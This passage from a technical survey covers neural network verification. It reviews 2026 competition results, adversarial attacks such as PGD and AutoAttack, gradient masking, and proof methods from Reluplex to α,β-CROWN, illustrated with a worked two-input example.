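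ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that analyse physical systems with controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 benchmarks with neural controllers. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach limit the growth of errors by describing the reachable states with polynomials that preserve much of the relationship between state and action. The fourth tool, immrax, mainly uses intervals and polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. The tools can also divide the initial states into smaller boxes and analyse each box separately.

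| Benchmark | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 50 | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 0.5 s | Proved, 0.1 s |
| Single pendulum | 20 | Proved, 4.1 s | Proved, 0.6 s | Proved, 4.1 s | Violated |
| Navigation, standard controller | 30 | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not proved | – |
| Navigation, robust controller | 30 | Proved, 2.3 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 7.6 s | Proved, 33 s |
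| Quadrotor | 50 | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 | Unknown | – | Unknown | – |
| Cart and pole | 500 | Proved for a smaller initial set, 227 s | Unknown | – | – |

*immrax assumes that the controller reacts continuously, so it has no separate control steps. A dash means that the report lists no result.

In the cruise-control benchmark, the car in front brakes suddenly, and for the next five seconds the gap must stay at or above 10 + 1.4v, where v is the speed of the car behind. All four tools proved this in a few seconds. The pendulum specification requires the angle to stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. Three tools proved it for a controller that updates every 0.05 seconds, while immrax found a violation for one that reacts continuously. These are different systems, so both results can be correct.

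The navigation results show that robust training can help outside security. A robot must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle. The developers trained one controller with standard training and another on whole sets of uncertain states. The second was far easier to verify, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the first.

Spacecraft docking is still unsolved. The spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that depends on its distance from the target. The controller behaves well in simulations, but CORA's reachable set grows until it is too large to prove anything. JuliaReach produced a proof only when the range of initial velocities was halved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear specification. For the cart and pole, they suggest that the frequent control steps make the tools' estimates too loose.

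VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, advises pilots to climb or descend. The specification requires a vertical gap of more than 100 feet at each of the first ten steps, and whether it holds can depend on how the pilot responds. At an initial descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the specification for a pilot who always chooses the middle permitted acceleration, but found a violation for one who always chooses the worst. The aircraft start 25 seconds apart horizontally and are still 15 seconds apart after the tenth step, so a violation is not necessarily a near-collision.

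These controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The organisers reused all 12 benchmarks from 2025. The tools proved or disproved almost the same instances as before, though JuliaReach became faster on several.

### Comparing two runs or two networks

Monotonicity is a relational property, meaning that it compares two runs of a network. Other relational properties compare two networks. After retraining or compressing a network f, for example, a developer may want to show that the new version g behaves almost identically:

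|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every allowed x.

A weaker version requires only that both networks choose the same class. Neither version requires the developer to specify the correct answer, because the old network serves as the reference.

Analysing the two networks separately can give a very loose bound on the difference between their outputs. If f and g are identical and each has outputs between 0 and 1, separate bounds show only that they differ by at most 1, although the true difference is 0. A verifier gets much tighter bounds by tracking the difference between the two networks layer by layer.

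In 2026 VNN-COMP introduced two relational benchmarks based on ACAS Xu, both written in VNN-LIB 2.0. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* gives results for both but no descriptions, because the organisers had not yet received them. Judging by its name, the isomorphic benchmark compares networks with the same structure but different weights. α,β-CROWN proved 46 of its 50 instances and found counterexamples for the other four. PyRAT proved 40, Vibecheck 34 and CORA 28.

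On the monotonic benchmark, four verifiers found counterexamples for all 50 instances, and CORA found them for 47. The networks are not necessarily faulty, since none of the ten original ACAS Xu properties requires a score to rise or fall steadily with an input. The benchmark also does not test how well the tools can prove monotonicity, because the property fails in every instance.

### Aviation and international standards

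Aircraft manufacturers need approval from a certification authority before they can use a network in a safety-critical function. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, contributed a benchmark to VNN-COMP to bring verification researchers and the industry closer. The benchmark's three networks use sensor readings to predict how long a mechanical component will last. The specifications include robustness when 2 to 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%, and monotonicity under shifts of 5% to 20%. Others require the prediction to stay within an expected range when the inputs are within given ranges. Seven verifiers decided all 62 instances, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for 17.

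In its description of the benchmark, Collins presents assessing a trained model's correctness and robustness as a crucial step in showing that the model has no unintended functions. To support this view, it cites *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, a technical report it published with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in April 2023. The report is a study and does not set certification rules.

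ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them binding.

*On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues) argues that regulators should require guarantees before companies release machine-learning systems commercially, as they do for other safety-critical software. It also objects that most researchers verify a model in isolation. A system is safe only if all its components and their interactions are safe, and each component may need a different verification method.

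## Searching for a counterexample with attacks

Random tests easily miss rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). An attack is more efficient because it uses the network to guide the search. Most attacks use the gradient of the loss to find inputs with a higher loss, since a high enough loss means a wrong answer. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each number in the input increases.

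### Projected gradient descent

The most widely used attack of this kind is projected gradient descent, or PGD. With an L-infinity limit of epsilon, it works as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at that point.
3. Move every input number by a fixed step α, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
4. If a number has left its allowed range, set it to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
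5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often 100 times or more, then start again from another random point.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

x ← clip(x + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x)).

The fast gradient sign method is the one-step version, with a single step of size epsilon from the original input.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much PGD's starting point matters by running it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. For each image, the runs ended at different points but with similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated points with much higher losses might exist.

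### The worked example at epsilon = 1.3

The two-input network from the worked example has the margin 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At epsilon = 1.3 the network is not robust, because at the point (1.3, 0) both ReLUs return 1.3 and the margin is −0.1.

An attack that starts at the centre, (0, 0), misses this. Both ReLUs receive an input of exactly 0 there, and machine-learning software conventionally treats the slope of a ReLU at 0 as 0. The gradient is therefore zero, so the attack stays at the centre and returns a margin of 2.5, however many steps we allow.

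Random starts help. The diagonals divide the square into four equal quarters, and PGD behaves differently in each:

| Starting quarter | Margin there | Direction of each step | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.5 − 2x₁ | Right | −0.1, on the right edge |
| Top | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | Up and right | −0.1, at (1.3, 1.3) |
| Bottom | 2.5 − x₁ + x₂ | Down and right | −0.1, at (1.3, −1.3) |
| Left | 2.5 | None, because the gradient is zero | 2.5, at the starting point |

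With a step of 0.4, for example, a run from (0.2, 0.5) goes to (0.6, 0.9), then (1.0, 1.3), then (1.3, 1.3), and the margin falls from 1.8 to −0.1. A run fails only if it starts in the left quarter. The probability that ten independent runs all fail is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million.

That figure depends on knowing how large the flat region is. If it covered 99% of the perturbation set, all ten runs would fail about 90% of the time. In a real network nobody knows this share in advance, so the number of restarts does not give a probability that the network is robust.

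### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients give an attack no useful direction, even though adversarial examples may exist. A defence that masks gradients can look effective when it has only stopped the attack from finding any.

Suppose we try to defend the example network by rounding each input to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to the input then usually leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never moves from its starting point. It succeeds only if it starts at a counterexample, and counterexamples make up about 2% of the square. One of them is still (1.3, 0), where the margin is −0.1.

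An attacker who knows about the rounding can easily get past it by running the network with rounding but computing the gradient as if the rounding were absent. Since rounding moves each input by at most 0.05, this gradient is nearly always a good guide, and PGD again succeeds from about three quarters of the starting points. An attack like this, designed around a particular defence, is called an adaptive attack.

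### How published defences failed

Many published defences failed in much the same way. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven relied on masked gradients, and adaptive attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

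Some of the seven defenses used operations with no useful gradient, and Athalye and colleagues replaced these with smooth approximations when computing the gradient. For defenses that added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

One defence, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against its developers' own attack at an L-infinity distance of 0.031. The adaptive attack reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust.

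Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks work better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger perturbation set does not make attacks more successful.

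The rounded network shows the fourth sign, because PGD from the centre finds no counterexample, while 100 random points have about an 87% chance of including one. But a network can have masked gradients without showing any of the signs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise treating the list as a conclusive test, particularly for defences that add random noise.

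Carlini and colleagues responded to this history in 2019 by publishing rules for evaluating defences. Under these rules, researchers should state a precise threat model, assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and try to break their own defence with attacks designed for it, because a failed attack with default settings is very weak evidence of robustness. An adversarial example outside the stated limits may be informative, but it does not refute the robustness claimed for the defence.

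By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some adaptive evaluation. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they examined. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers. Researchers had often tested a new defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack. No single attack would have broken all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

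### AutoAttack

A fixed test can catch many weak evaluations, even if no automatic test can replace adaptive attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

| Attack | How it searches | Largest shortfall against the best of the four |
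|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD with the usual loss and an automatic step size | 89 points |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | The same search with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | Under 12 points |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that produces a given wrong class | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Random search with 5,000 queries and no gradients | 70 points |

The last column gives the worst result on any of the tested networks, in percentage points of robust accuracy. Three of the four attacks fail badly on at least one network, but every network has at least one attack that works well on it.

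The first two attacks correct weaknesses in ordinary PGD, whose fixed step size may be too large or too small. They start with a step size of twice epsilon and halve it when fewer than 75% of recent steps have raised the loss, or when progress has stalled. After each halving, they continue from the best point found so far.

The second loss, DLR, is designed to work even when a network's scores are very large. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change the network's answers, but the probability of the correct class often rounds to 1, and the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss then rounds to 0. The DLR loss divides one difference between scores by another, so the factor of 1,000 cancels out. On one CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% accuracy on unmodified images, APGD-CE lowered accuracy only to 79.7%, while targeted APGD-DLR lowered it to 41.2%.

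Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. For 48 of them, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The original evaluation of the remaining network used PGD with 180 restarts and found a robust accuracy only 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack did. Adversarial training remained effective. For example, the robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network trained by Mądry and colleagues fell only from the reported 47% to 44%.

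AutoAttack became the standard test on RobustBench, a leaderboard for defences (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022). But Croce and Hein recommend it only as a minimum test, which is compatible with the view that each defence also needs its own adaptive attack.

AutoAttack came close to the true robust accuracy of one of the MNIST networks. At an L-infinity distance of 0.3, verification proved that this accuracy was at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack showed that it was at most 93.96%, which leaves about 64 of the 10,000 test images undecided. The three gradient-based attacks alone gave upper bounds between 94.88% and 96.84%, and Square Attack accounted for most of the improvement over them.

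### Measuring attacks with a verifier

A verifier can also show how far an attack falls short of the best possible result. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to find the closest adversarial example to an image. They started with an example from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, then used Reluplex to check whether another existed within half that distance. Finding one lowered the upper limit on the minimum distance, and proving that none existed raised the lower limit. They kept halving the gap between the limits until it was below 0.001.

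The tests used two small MNIST classifiers with the same architecture and fewer than 100 hidden neurons each. One had standard training and the other had adversarial training. Each search paired one of ten images with one of its nine wrong labels, which gave 90 searches per network and distance measure. The table covers only the searches that finished. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels.

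| Training | Distance | Searches finished | Average found by the attack | Average closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Adversarial | L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| Standard | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 |
| Adversarial | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 |

For L-infinity, the attack was on average within about 12% of the optimum on both networks. But in many cases, the closest example was 30% or 40% nearer than the one the attack found. The attack had stopped at a local minimum, where every small step makes the result worse even though a better point exists elsewhere. Unlike in the two-input example, taking random steps before the search did not help much.

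The same method can test adversarial training without depending on the strength of an attack. For the 35 L-infinity searches that finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average distance to the closest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. If adversarial training had only masked the gradients, the attack would have overestimated this distance by much more on the adversarially trained network than on the standard one, but the gap was about the same. In seven of the 35 cases, adversarial training reduced the distance to the closest adversarial example, by an average of 12.8%.

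The factor of 4.2 may be too high for typical images, because Reluplex finished mainly on the easier cases. On the standard network, the attack's average distance was 0.042 for the finished searches but 0.063 for all 90. Over all 90 searches on each network, the attack's distances grew by a factor of about 3.5.

The method belongs to both attack research and verification. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of attack research, lists it as the "ground truth attack", although it works by calling a verifier repeatedly.

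### Attacking other specifications

Attack software usually expects a classifier, an input and a distance limit, but many of the specifications in the previous section do not have that form. *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) showed how to convert them so that existing attacks could search for violations.

The documentation of a related tool, DNNV's *Property Reduction*, includes an example about DroNet, a network that steers a drone. DroNet takes a greyscale image and outputs a steering angle and a probability of collision. The specification requires the angle to stay between −5 and 5 degrees whenever the collision probability is at most 0.1.

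We can turn this into a robustness problem in three steps. First, we split the violation into two cases, one for steering too far in each direction. Second, for the case above 5 degrees, we add a small layer to the end of the network that computes

v = ReLU(probability − 0.1) + ReLU(5 − angle).

The value v is positive while at least one condition for the violation is unmet, and reaches 0 when both are met (the borderline case of exactly 5 degrees needs separate treatment). An attack can therefore minimise v as it would a margin. Third, we describe the allowed inputs as a perturbation set. The specification covers all images with pixels from 0 to 1, which are the images within L-infinity distance 0.5 of a uniform grey image.

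Shriver and colleagues' tool, DNNF, performs such conversions automatically. It entered the 2021 verification competition with PGD as its search method, and *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) notes that DNNF never attempts a proof. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) applies DNNF to a network built from data about a physical system. A counterexample found this way shows that the network violates the property, so engineers still have to test it on the real system.

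### Attacking first, then proving

No verifier can prove a false property, so an attack that quickly finds a counterexample can save hours of futile proof attempts. Of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, six have descriptions that include some search for counterexamples. NNV tries a fixed number of sample inputs before it attempts a proof, while Agate, a newer tool, runs an attack and a proof method in parallel.

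Benchmark designers use attacks as well. For the competition's vision-transformer benchmark, they removed most images for which PGD, with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, found an adversarial example. SoundnessBench instead deliberately includes counterexamples that PGD is unlikely to find, to expose verifiers that report false proofs.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered a deliberately minimal tool, SuperSimple, to show how much basic methods can do. It runs PGD first. If that fails, it computes simple bounds on the outputs, and if these do not prove the property, it returns "unknown". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* gives these results for the regular track:

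| Tool | Place | Benchmarks | Counterexamples | Proofs | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 24 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 22 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 17 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 11 | 355 | 204 | 2 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner, but only 27% as many proofs. It found slightly more counterexamples than NeuralSAT, which placed fourth. On these benchmarks, the leading tools' advantage therefore comes mostly from better proof methods. SuperSimple appears in fewer benchmarks and ran without a graphics processor, so the comparison somewhat understates what its methods can do. Its 14 incorrect results or missing counterexamples greatly lowered its score, because a wrong answer loses 150 points and a correct one earns 10.

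The winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182 counterexamples, but more may exist. It left about 200 of the 3,373 instances unsolved, and some of those properties may also be false.

SobolBox searches by sampling and optimisation, but it sometimes reports "unsat" when the outputs it has found stay clear of a violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. The competition still counted 204 of them as proofs, because when tools disagree, its rules put the burden of proof on the tool that claims a violation.

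## Proving that no counterexample exists

At epsilon = 1, every attack on the two-input example fails. The lowest margin PGD can reach is 0.5, for example at (1, 0). A verifier can check the whole square exactly, by working through the possible combinations of ReLU cases, or approximately, by computing a lower bound on the margin. The best current tools combine both approaches.

### Why exact proof is hard

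A ReLU is active when it passes its input on and inactive when it returns 0. Once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, a linear-programming solver can find the lowest margin quickly. The example has only four combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, but an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90.

A clever method can skip most combinations on many networks, but probably not on all of them. Katz and colleagues gave a proof in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, by turning a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can compute this clause:

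y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

When a = b = 0 and c = 1, the clause is false and y = 0. For the other seven combinations, y = 1. The network adds up the results of all n clauses, and the specification requires the verifier to determine whether any input makes the sum equal n. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

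Network inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the proof needs extra ReLUs to rule out values such as 0.5. For each input x, the 2017 construction computes ReLU(δ − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + δ), where δ is very small, and requires a result between 0 and δ. This does not rule out x = 0.5, which gives 0. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be 0 instead leaves only 0 and 1, because this expression equals the distance from x to the nearer of the two.

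The NP-completeness result still holds, and *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem is already NP-hard for networks with a single layer and simple specifications. It also shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLUs and not from the input values. If we know which ReLUs are active, linear programming can solve the rest of the problem.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and tools often do much better. The VNN-COMP benchmark SAT ReLU consists of 100 random 3-SAT formulas written as networks, with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses. In 2026 four tools solved all 100, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Two others, NNV and n2v, found all 50 counterexamples but proved none of the 50 true properties.

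### The first exact methods

Reluplex and mixed-integer programming were the first exact methods to become widely known. Both are now mainly of historical interest as complete verifiers, though later tools reuse parts of them.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear constraints. Simplex starts with values that violate some constraints and repairs the violations one at a time. Reluplex gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function, such as an input of −1 with an output of 3. It then repairs the violation by changing one of the two values. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after repairing the same ReLU five times.

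Katz and colleagues often had to split on only about 10% of the ReLUs, because the bounds they derived settled the rest. In their 41 proofs of ACAS Xu property 1, the deepest chain of splits contained 47 of the 300 ReLUs on average. The proofs still needed about 1.5 million splits in total.

Mixed-integer programming describes each ReLU with linear constraints and one extra variable, a, which must be 0 or 1. If the ReLU's input z lies between l (negative) and u (positive), its output h must satisfy

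h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

These constraints force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. A general-purpose solver then searches for suitable values of a.

Katz and colleagues tried a version of this with the commercial solver Gurobi on eight simple properties of ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit for each. Gurobi could avoid splitting into cases on three properties and solved each of them in about a second, but it timed out on the other five. Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

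The comparison probably understated how well mixed-integer programming can perform, because the encoding used one very large constant in place of l and u. During its search, a solver temporarily lets the binary variable a take any value between 0 and 1. With l = −2 and u = 2, an input of z = 0 then allows an output of up to 1, when the correct value is 0. A constant of 1,000 allows an output of up to 500. Such loose limits rule out very little, so the solver has to split more often. α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, but it computes tight values of l and u first.

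Reluplex took hours to complete ACAS Xu proofs that now take seconds. In 2026, PyRAT decided more than 120 of the 186 instances in under three seconds each, although it ran on much newer hardware.

### Interval bounds

The simplest approximate method computes a range for every node, layer by layer. Suppose a node computes

z = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d,

where each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. The lowest possible z uses lᵢ wherever the weight wᵢ is positive and uᵢ wherever it is negative:

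lowest z = b + Σ wᵢlᵢ (positive weights) + Σ wᵢuᵢ (negative weights).

Swapping lᵢ and uᵢ gives the highest value. A ReLU then turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

In the example at epsilon = 1, both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ range from −2 to 2, so h₁ and h₂ each range from 0 to 2. The margin is therefore at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5, which is too low to prove that no counterexample exists.

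The bound is loose because h₁ reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and h₂ only at (1, −1), and interval arithmetic doesn't account for their dependence on the same inputs. For a general epsilon, the bound is 2.5 − 4 × epsilon, which proves robustness only for epsilon below 0.625. The calculation takes only about as much computation as two runs of the network, but the bounds usually get looser with each layer. Interval arithmetic therefore works best on networks trained to suit it.

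### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps more of the relationship between nodes by replacing each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. For a ReLU whose input ranges from l to u, with l < 0 < u, *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the usual pair:

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

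The upper line joins the ReLU's values at l and u. A ReLU with l < 0 < u is called unstable because it can be active or inactive. A stable ReLU needs no approximation, since it always returns z (if l ≥ 0) or always returns 0 (if u ≤ 0).

CROWN, a method from 2018, uses these lines to work backwards from the output:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLU outputs.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU with its lower line if its weight is positive and its upper line if its weight is negative. The result can never exceed the true margin.
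3. Express each z through the layer before it, and repeat until only the inputs remain.
4. Find the lowest value of the resulting linear formula on the perturbation set.

For the example at epsilon = 1, both upper lines are z/2 + 1. Substituting them gives

margin ≥ 2.5 − [(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1] − [(x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1] = 0.5 − x₁.

The two x₂ terms cancel, which interval arithmetic could not detect. The lowest value of 0.5 − x₁ on the square is −0.5, at x₁ = 1. This is 1 higher than the interval bound, but still too low to rule out a counterexample.

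### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose, a verifier can divide the problem and compute a new bound for each part. If B₁ and B₂ together cover the perturbation set B, and L₁ and L₂ are lower bounds on the margin in each part, then

lowest margin on B ≥ min(L₁, L₂).

Branch and bound repeats this step on every part whose bound is not yet positive. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), the search ends when the verifier has either proved every part or found a counterexample in one of them.

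Let's split the example on the sign of x₁ + x₂, which settles the first ReLU:

| Case | Upper bound on h₁ + h₂ | Lower bound on margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | 0.5 | Proved |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | −0.5 | Split on x₁ − x₂ |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 0.5 | Proved |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 0.5 | Proved |

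The three proved cases cover the whole square, so the network is locally robust at (0, 0) for epsilon = 1. We needed three cases instead of four because the first bound was good enough when x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. The attack had already found a margin of 0.5, so 0.5 is the exact minimum.

The same calculations work for any epsilon:

| Method | Lower bound on margin | At epsilon = 1 | Proves robustness for |
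|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2.5 − 4 × epsilon | −1.5 | epsilon below 0.625 |
| Linear relaxation | 2.5 − 3 × epsilon | −0.5 | epsilon below 0.833 |
| Branch and bound | 2.5 − 2 × epsilon | 0.5 | epsilon below 1.25 |

Only the last row is exact. At epsilon = 1.25 the margin reaches 0 at (1.25, 0), which counts as a failure.

A verifier can also split the input range. If we cut the square at x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 0.5, linear relaxation gives lower bounds of 1.17, 0.7 and 0.1 for the three strips. This also proves that no counterexample exists, although it shows only that the margin is at least 0.1. PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks, which usually have too many inputs for input splitting to be practical.

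The choice of split largely determines the running time. Splitting on a ReLU that barely affects the margin creates two problems almost as hard as the original. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes the search tree as growing exponentially, so verifiers rely on heuristics to choose splits and discard impossible cases. A proof that needed every combination of 40 ReLUs would have about a trillion cases.

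### When the attack and the proof both fail

Suppose we had run only the attack and the linear relaxation at epsilon = 1. Neither would have settled the question, but together they would have shown that

−0.5 ≤ lowest margin ≤ 0.5.

The property is decided as soon as both sides have the same sign.

The same approach gives lower and upper bounds on the largest distance at which a network is robust, as Carlini and colleagues showed with Reluplex. In the example, linear relaxation proves robustness at every distance below 0.833, and an attack can find counterexamples at 1.25 and above, so the largest robust distance is between 0.833 and 1.25.

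A network's true robust accuracy on a test set is at least its certified accuracy and at most its empirical robust accuracy. The gap between these limits can be large enough to change which network looks better. Konstantin Kaulen, who contributed a benchmark of hard-to-verify networks to VNN-COMP 2026, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at an L-infinity distance of 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Both networks below were trained to make proofs easier.

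| Network | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Range for true robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| Wider | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |

The standard network has higher certified accuracy, but the wider one could still be more robust, because the verifier ran out of time on more than twice as many images for the wider network as for the standard one.

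### What α,β-CROWN adds

α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won the competition in both 2025 and 2026. It combines CROWN with branch and bound and adds several improvements.

**Optimised slopes.** The lower line α·z is valid for every α between 0 and 1, but some values give much tighter bounds. For a different network with the margin 0.2 + ReLU(z) − 0.5z, where z ranges from −1 to 1, both α = 0 and α = 1 give a lower bound of −0.3. With α = 0.5, the two z terms cancel and the bound is 0.2, which is the true minimum. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes with gradient ascent, much as an attack uses gradients to search for adversarial inputs. Any slope in the allowed range gives a correct bound, so the bound is still valid if the search stops early, though it may be looser.

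**Split constraints.** After a split, the verifier knows the sign of some z, but ordinary bound propagation may not make full use of this. *Closing the Loop* explains that it handles each neuron separately and cannot carry the condition through the network. The β in the tool's name is a multiplier that brings the condition into the bound. If L(x) is a linear lower bound on the margin and the current case requires z(x) ≥ 0, then for every β ≥ 0

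lowest margin in this case ≥ lowest value of L(x) − β·z(x) on the whole set B.

Where z ≥ 0, subtracting β·z never raises L, so the lower bound remains correct. Suppose L = 1 + x₁ + x₂ on the square at epsilon = 1, and the case requires z = x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. Without this condition, the lowest value of L is −1. With β = 1, the x terms cancel and the bound becomes 1. α,β-CROWN optimises β together with the slopes.

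**Cutting planes.** Better slopes for the lower lines cannot help the two-input example, because its margin bound depends only on the upper lines. No method that encloses each ReLU separately in a convex region can improve on −0.5 without splitting. The smallest convex region containing a ReLU's graph from l to u is a triangle whose top edge is the upper line. At (1, 0), both ReLUs have an input of 1, but the triangle allows each to return 1.5 instead of 1, which gives a margin of 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. Researchers call the limit on such methods the convex relaxation barrier.

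A verifier can get past the barrier by considering several ReLUs together. A cutting plane is an extra linear constraint that every real input satisfies but that rules out some impossible combinations. In the example, h₁ + h₂ always equals 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 2x₁, and none of these exceeds x₁ + 1 on the square. We can therefore add the constraint

h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1.

The separate upper lines give only h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2. With the new constraint, the margin is at least 1.5 − x₁, so at least 0.5, without splitting. In a large network, the hard part is finding constraints that help. BICCOS, a component of α,β-CROWN, derives them from the branch-and-bound search.

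The bounds for different cases require the same operations on different numbers, so a graphics processor (GPU) can compute many of them at once. Bound propagation is better suited to this than simplex, which makes its repairs step by step. GPU memory then becomes a limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard implementations must fit all the weights and relaxation coefficients on one GPU. They adapted two techniques from training large models to spread this data over several GPUs.

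In 2025 the team also added Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a case's input region that cannot contain a counterexample and tightens the bounds inside the network. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it can cut both problem size and running time by more than half when verifying Lyapunov functions.

### The 2026 competition

The regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 24 benchmarks. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others a proportional score, so the maximum was 2,400.

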